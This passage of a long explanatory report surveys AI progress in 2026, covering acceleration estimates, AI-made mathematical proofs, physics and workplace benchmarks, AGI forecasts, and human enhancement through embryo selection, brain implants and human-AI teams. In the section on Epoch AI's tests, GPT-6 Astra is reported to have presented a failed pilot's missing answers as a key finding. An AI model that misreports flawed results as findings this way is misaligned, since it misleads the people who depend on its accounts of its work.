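| 3 months | 0.48 years of progress | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 15 months | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

The cases differ by a few weeks of progress after three months, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, but by years of progress after fifteen months. In the third case the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months, so real progress would have to depart from it before then. Anthropic's index since October 2025 is compatible with either a single jump or the early part of a compounding curve. The two will probably be hard to tell apart before the second half of 2027, unless the pace changes much more sharply than in this example.

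METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That is some evidence for compounding, but Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Continued acceleration over a year also wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic plans to keep adding people and chips, and a test would have to subtract the contribution of those additions.

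Regular figures on research computing would help most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. If research computing at Anthropic had grown no faster in 2026 than in 2024, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and METR's 80% would be much better supported. If it had jumped just as the scores began rising faster, less of the speedup would be attributable to AI.

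The share of research that AI performs is a weaker guide to the pace of progress. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share can approach 100% without progress speeding up. AI already writes most of DeepMind's production code, but the lab saw no acceleration.

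Repeating METR's fixed-task trial with every new model would show whether each generation adds as much to researchers' speed as the last. If the ratio stayed at 1.8 for several generations, on tasks that include choosing what to investigate, that would be strong evidence of a loop. A fall towards 1 would suggest that AI had already taken over the parts of the job it was going to. The trials would need new tasks each time, because there is a limit to how much a script can be sped up.

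Public discoveries offer evidence that doesn't depend on access to any company. In August 2026 two METR researchers examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three, because better ones can be used directly in the next model. A surge of new theorems or software flaws shows that AI has become good at finding them, but it could continue for years without making AI improve any faster.

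## Where are humans still ahead, and how long do forecasters expect that to last?

Machines' lead is clearest in mathematics. Two months after the Navier–Stokes result, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei (Linford, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, 2026). Later in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Linford's *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026) reports that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, but that the proof checker Lean has verified every step of a version written for it.

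GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. AI also needs less expert help than it used to. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal training in mathematics.

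### Solving problems and choosing them

Chandra and colleagues tested whether the same skill extends to theoretical physics. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighboring fields would need much longer. Five AI agents tried each problem without hints.

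GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, for an average of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the better of two open-weight models got 27. Without web access, Astra and Opus each got 46, so they had apparently memorized much of the physics literature. The testers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts' solutions turned out to be mistaken. Astra missed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the other agents solved it either.

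These were "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. Each agent had only one run. Some of the experts had used AI to work out their own solutions, so the testers can't rule out that answers leaked, but a few leaked answers couldn't account for a score of 49.

Before anyone can do a calculation in physics, someone has to build a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues find current agents weak at these earlier steps. When a problem proves too hard, agents rarely find an easier one that is just as interesting, as a good physicist would try to do. When asked to suggest new problems, they dwell on details that a person might find dull. This assessment comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations, so it is much weaker evidence than the test scores. Their October remark that agents had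 made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics also soon became outdated, if the Yang–Mills proof counts as physics.

In mathematics too, people had posed the famous problems that AI solved. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI could now solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal of understanding (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The prose draft of the Riemann proof, for example, would take seven years to read at five minutes a page and eight hours a day. A computer has checked that the hypothesis is true, but people may be a long way from understanding why.

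Cheap, repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's poor judgment. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, an average run of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took 1.7 hours and cost $27. A physicist could therefore pay for a hundred runs and keep the best result, as long as someone can tell which one is best.

### Work that someone has to accept

Most paid work can't be graded against an answer key, so Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried this with his own job, in February 2026. In his test the AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

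In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in a second round in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models in the October round met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

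In one failure from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness is especially limiting because a model that can't tell which version is better won't gain much from trying again.

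An AI that scores 82% may be able to do much less than 82% of the job. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet all 20 half the time, it would need about a 97% chance of meeting each one. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a model can improve for a long time before anyone hands over a whole task to it.

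Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points within weeks, and the whole gain came from Anthropic's model.

People also do better than AI in tests of other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each AI agent's result with a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a sixfold rise, but the professionals still did better on more than four projects in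 five.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scores 12% on their test of professional work in fields from chip design to law. This score is hard to interpret because they designed the test to be difficult for the strongest models, and no single professional would do well across so many fields.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is more positive, advertising "professional outputs that match industry standards" for the same model that averaged 65% at Epoch AI. Both descriptions could be fair, since standards vary between workplaces, but OpenAI was selling the model, while Epoch AI's staff were judging whether it could replace them.

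### Learning from a few examples

People have largely lost their once clear lead at learning unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compares this with scores that older models got under less favorable conditions, without help in keeping their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, considers the result a real advance in interactive reasoning but has warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. Within six months, the best models also went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart.

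Models are worse at picking up an unstated standard from examples. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a staff designer given the same task produced a simple, clear one. In a game, the player sees the result of every move and soon notices a wrong guess, but someone learning from a folder of good charts has to work out which features matter without that feedback.

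A new designer might make a mistake in the first week but would remember the correction. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it relies on notes or on whatever fits into the text it is working from. People also learn from far less total experience than large language models, which developers train on trillions of words.

### Physical skill

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is relatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The results of 2026 fit his observation well.

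Robots also have less data to learn from. Language models were trained on a huge supply of writing that was already online, but nobody has recorded grip, weight and balance on that scale. A robot can gather such data only as fast as it moves, unless engineers can simulate the task accurately. Driving is a partial exception. Companies have collected a great deal of data on the road, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

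The analyst Dion Hinchcliffe expects AI to disrupt office work first and humanoid robots to follow later (*The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). Most forecasters define their milestones in terms of mental work, so their dates don't cover physical work. Even if those dates are right, people could still be better than machines at plumbing and nursing for some time.

### Which definitions put humans ahead?

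If intelligence is measured by how well one solves hard problems with definite answers, machines now outperform nearly everyone. But they aren't yet superintelligent, because they can't reliably draft even a short research article to Epoch AI's standard.

People's lead on Epoch AI's tasks has lasted from February to November. The economist Noah Smith nevertheless argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", because people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as fast as anyone can identify them. He is right about ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, but people are still ahead on Epoch AI's tasks, even if that lead will probably vanish soon.

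Mollick (2026) sets a lower bar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He no longer finds the gaps in simple errors or made-up facts, so they are harder to describe. He notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, whether humans are still ahead depends on what counts as experience. Astra needs fewer moves than a typical person to learn a new puzzle game, but if its training also counts, people learn far more from far less experience. Legg and Hutter's universal measure doesn't settle whether humans are ahead.

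Any single score also depends on how it combines strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an expert human scores 1 on each of five abilities, and a machine scores 10 in mathematics, 3 in programming, 1 in data analysis, 0.5 in judgment and 0.1 in physical work. The machine's ordinary average is 2.9, so it looks nearly three times as able as the expert. Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root gives 1.08, which is roughly a tie. If a job needs all five abilities and the weakest one limits the result, the machine is a tenth as good as the expert.

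The choice also matters for real models. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post wrote that GPT-5 scored about 57% on a set of tests covering ten mental abilities, but about 24% under a method that penalizes uneven results. So people who agree about every test can still disagree about whether humans are ahead.

### What forecasters expect

Some people building AI think it has already reached human level. According to Latent Space, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived. Others give dates up to 2050, though for different milestones.

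DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who proposed the universal measure with Hutter, now uses a scale based on people. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In late November 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

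Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has also moved his date closer. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Passing would require the kind of theory-building that Chandra and colleagues find lacking. Getting 49 calculations right or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough.

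The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anthropic asked its staff and the American public in August about a Nobel-level discovery, and published the answers in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
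| Legg, in the earlier interview | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across the board | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
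| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median of 2050 |
| Anthropic staff who responded | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The panel's median dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they would be later if they included panelists' doubts that it will. The panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics.

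These forecasters have mostly moved their dates closer. Legg previously gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and Lifland and colleagues lengthened their estimates in late 2025, then shortened them twice in 2026. Todd thinks his March 2025 forecasts were too slow, although he was right that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would keep working. Tadepalli, a partial exception, argued in late 2026 against expecting superintelligence in 2027.

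### Different milestones or different speeds?

Legg's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the choice of milestone affects the date. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, somewhere in the early 2030s. The expert panel's median is more than fifteen years later still. The panel's milestone may be harder in one respect, because a single occupation that is hard for AI could delay it for years, although Legg's full AGI is harder in another, because it includes inventing scientific theories, which few professionals do. Different definitions therefore probably explain less than half of the gap between Legg and the panel.

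Anthropic's survey asked its staff and the public the same question, which allows a more direct comparison. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 differed by 52 percentage points. They must therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, or about how far today's abilities are from such a discovery.

Compounding progress can greatly shorten the time to a milestone. Suppose one milestone is 6 years away at today's pace and a harder one is 24 years away. The table shows how long each would take if the pace stayed the same, or if it doubled every time AI made a given number of years' worth of progress at today's pace.

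| Distance at today's pace | Pace stays the same | Pace doubles with every 8 years' worth of progress | Pace doubles with every 4 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 24 years | 24 years | 10.1 years | 5.7 years |

So if two people agree that the harder milestone is 24 years away at today's pace, one could still forecast 2050 and the other 2032. The equation reaches infinity about a month after the 5.7-year mark, so real progress would presumably be slower than it predicts.

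Compounding also makes the choice of milestone less important. The two milestones are 18 years apart at a constant pace but two years apart in the last column. The exact definition of AGI therefore matters little to someone who expects a strong feedback loop, but it can move the date by decades for someone who expects steady progress. This is why the spread doesn't divide neatly into a part due to definitions and a part due to views about speed. Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI suggests he either expects progress to speed up or thinks the two are close together.

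### Who has a stake

Legg and Hassabis founded a company that Google now owns, and Brockman was announcing a product. Anthropic's staff work for a company whose shares began trading in November. All of them gain if customers and investors expect rapid progress, and people who already expect it are more likely to join such companies. But they see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their forecasts may also reflect better information.

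The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters have less commercial interest in their forecasts than company leaders do. However, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than any other group. Company leaders' six-month forecasts took six to eighteen months to come true. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years were delayed in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But Todd compared only short forecasts, and the errors could be much larger over several years.

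## Could humans keep pace by enhancing themselves or working with machines?

All those forecasts compare AI with people as they are today. People could become more capable through genetics, computers wired to the brain, or working with AI. To keep their lead, they would have to improve about as fast as machines, and METR's time horizon has been doubling in months.

### Rising test scores

People's scores on intelligence tests rose quickly during the twentieth century. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that average scores in many countries had gone up by about three points a decade. At that rate, scores rise by 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation, in a 25-year generation. The official average stayed at 100 because publishers rescale each new edition, but people taking an old edition did better than earlier generations had.

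A gain of thirty points in a century is hard to take literally, because it would mean that the average person in 1900 had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so schooling and modern work probably gave people practice at the kind of thinking the tests require.

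The rise has since stopped or reversed in several rich countries, including Denmark, Finland and Norway. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall among brothers, so a change in which families have children can't explain it. Something in the environment raised the scores and later lowered them, and nobody knows how to make them rise again.

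### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and combine the small effects of many genetic variants into a "polygenic score" for intelligence. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a random choice is

$$\text{gain} = a \times s \times k_n$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, among one couple's embryos, of the trait the score predicts. The accuracy $a$ is the correlation between score and outcome, and $k_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ embryos is above the average. It rises from 0.56 for two embryos to 1.54 for ten and only 3.24 for a thousand.

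Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated the gains if the genetic part of intelligence could be predicted perfectly. They simulated 10 million couples and set $s$ at 7.5 points, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes as conservative. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the scores available at the time and found much smaller gains. The table also includes their figure for ten embryos, from Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, and projections by the American company Nucleus Genomics.

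| Embryos | Perfect predictor | Real predictor, 2019 | Nucleus's projection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | | |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | | |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | | |

Nucleus's headline figure of 14.3 IQ points for ten embryos is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random can expect to gain half of that, or about 7 points. This projection is at least consistent with the formula. Nucleus's model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores within families, so $a$ is about 0.44, and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of up to about 11 points. Multiplying these by 1.54 also gives roughly 7 points.

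These are averages, and individual results vary widely. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of the 2019 study's team, reports that in large families the child with the top genetic score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time, and height is easier to predict than IQ. The scores also work much worse for people without European ancestry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that with 2016 predictors, after failed implantations and miscarriages, real patients would have gained less than one IQ point.

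Producing more embryos doesn't help much. By the estimates in *How to Make Superbabies*, going from 100 embryos to 200 adds a single point.

Four companies now offer embryo selection with polygenic scores, according to Live Science (2026). One of them, Herasight, advertises a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points and has accused Nucleus of making unreliable predictions (*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* covers the dispute). Nobody has yet followed selected children to adulthood to test the companies' predictions. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that this kind of screening isn't ready for clinical use, even when it is used to predict disease.

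### What selection adds in a generation

If every couple in the world used IVF, chose the best of five embryos and got the full 5.4-point gain, average IQ would rise by around 22 points over four generations, or about a century. Measured IQ rose by more than that in the twentieth century without any genetic selection. If only a tenth of parents took part, the average would rise by half a point per generation.

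Small shifts in an average matter more at the extremes. If the whole bell curve moved up by 5.4 points, about three times as many people would score above 145. That could be very good for science, but the most intelligent person alive would score only about five points higher.

The bigger problem with embryo selection is that it takes decades. A child from an embryo chosen today would turn 25 in 2052. The expert panel's median date for AI to outperform strong professionals is 2050, which is among the latest dates forecast. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects within fifty years.

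They saw more potential in iterated selection, which fits many generations into a few years of laboratory work. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Choosing the best of ten embryos each round could add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, though diminishing returns would make the real gains smaller. Adding 130 points to the average of 100 would give a score of 230, which no IQ test could confirm because there would be nobody to compare with.

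Nobody can do this with human cells yet, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it more than ten years away, perhaps decades. If the method became available in 2036 and the ten rounds took five years, the children would reach 25 in the late 2060s. Biological enhancement could therefore preserve the human lead only if AI progress stalled for a very long time. Even then, the enhanced people might use their abilities to restart that progress.

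### Wiring the brain to a computer

Adults could use a brain–computer interface without waiting a generation. These devices record or stimulate brain cell activity, and so far they mainly help people with disabilities. Neuralink's first user, who is paralyzed, could move a cursor by thought accurately enough to transmit about 8 bits per second. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute. English is predictable enough that each letter carries roughly one bit, so 62 words per minute is around 6 bits per second.

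That is life-changing for someone who can't speak, but a good typist does better with a keyboard. Faster implants will presumably come, but Bostrom argued in 2014, in a chapter that *SRG 4* summarizes, that they still probably wouldn't lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and healthy people already have an excellent connection to computers. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. We are limited by how fast we can make sense of information. In a 2025 paper, the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the overall pace of human thought and action at about 10 bits per second, even for expert typists and video-game players.

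If an engineer spends 10% of the working day reading and typing and the rest thinking, an instantaneous connection between brain and computer would make that engineer only 11% faster. To speed up the other 90%, the device would have to do the thinking itself. It would then be an AI, and it would work just as well without being implanted.

Bostrom did see some promise in implants. One had improved rats' performance on a simple memory task beyond its normal level, so a device can add a little capacity as well as bandwidth. But holding a few more items in memory would not be nearly enough to keep up with AI.

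### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), accepts that the extra thinking would happen outside the skull. He expects nanotechnology to connect our brains to layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud", giving us millions of times the computing power we were born with. He still dates this transformation, which he calls the singularity, to around 2045. He thinks we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens.

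His own timetable makes that hard to believe. According to the book's blurb, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, but the connection to our brains may not arrive until 2045. Unless earlier versions of the connection are very good, people would spend years well behind the machines before connecting to them and catching up.

If the cloud supplies a million times as much computing as the brain, the brain contributes only about one-millionth of the total. An operation in a brain may accomplish more than one in a data center, but it would have to accomplish far more for the brain to do a substantial share of the thinking. A machine that regularly had to get input from a brain would also probably lose to an otherwise identical machine that didn't.

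Kurzweil answers that the change would be gradual, and that a person who slowly acquires new parts remains the same person. This is a serious position on personal identity, and people who hold it can consistently say that humans kept up. But the position doesn't show that the original human abilities still matter to what the combined mind can do.

### Does the person make the team better?

People can work with AI without surgery, and they have done so longest in chess. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines. So human help was still valuable eight years after a computer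 beat the world champion.

Chess programs then became so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Players in top-level correspondence chess may still consult programs, but nearly all the games end in draws, so it is hard to see what the humans contribute.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in other work. They combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences in performance in standard deviations.

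| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. In a bird identification experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice.

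If people and AI make independent errors, at least one of them is right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, so a team that always knew which to trust would reach those scores. The bird team got most of the possible gain, while the hotel team did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when the AI is wrong. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference.

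In most of these experiments, a person made the final choice from a fixed set of options. Teams did better on open-ended work such as writing, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. The experiments also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, and they predate today's models. Newer AI is better than people at more tasks, so more tasks should now fall in the bottom row of the table.

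In theoretical physics, giving human experts the last word over a machine's answers may already make the results worse. In Chandra and colleagues' test, a team that did this would have scored lower than GPT-6 Astra alone, because some of the experts' own solutions were wrong.

Other ways of combining people and AI avoid this problem. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. A weaker diagnostician can improve a group's answer if its errors differ enough from the others' and it can't veto that answer.

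Human help also matters where AI can't yet finish a task alone, as with Epoch AI's office tasks and most code changes at Google DeepMind. But nearly all of the improvement in these teams of people and AI comes from the AI. For example, the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's fixed-task trial came from switching models, not from any change in the people.

### Who would still count as human?

A person born from a selected embryo is human by any ordinary definition. If such a person were more intelligent than every machine, humans would still be the most intelligent beings on Earth, but the timing makes this very unlikely unless AI progress stalls.

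Merging with machines would count as keeping pace only if we judge the whole combined system and call it human because of its history, as Kurzweil does. By that definition, humans could stay ahead indefinitely, even if the biological brain ended up contributing almost nothing. If human intelligence means only the abilities of the biological brain, humans would have lost the lead long before that point.

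For teams, the definition has to be even more generous. We could count AI as one more tool that people get credit for using, like books and instruments, but then humans could never fall behind, because a team can always match the best machine by letting it do the work. A more informative test is whether the result gets worse when the person is removed. It generally no longer does in chess, but it still does in medical diagnosis and most of Epoch AI's office work, where an assisted human can reasonably claim to be ahead of the machine alone.
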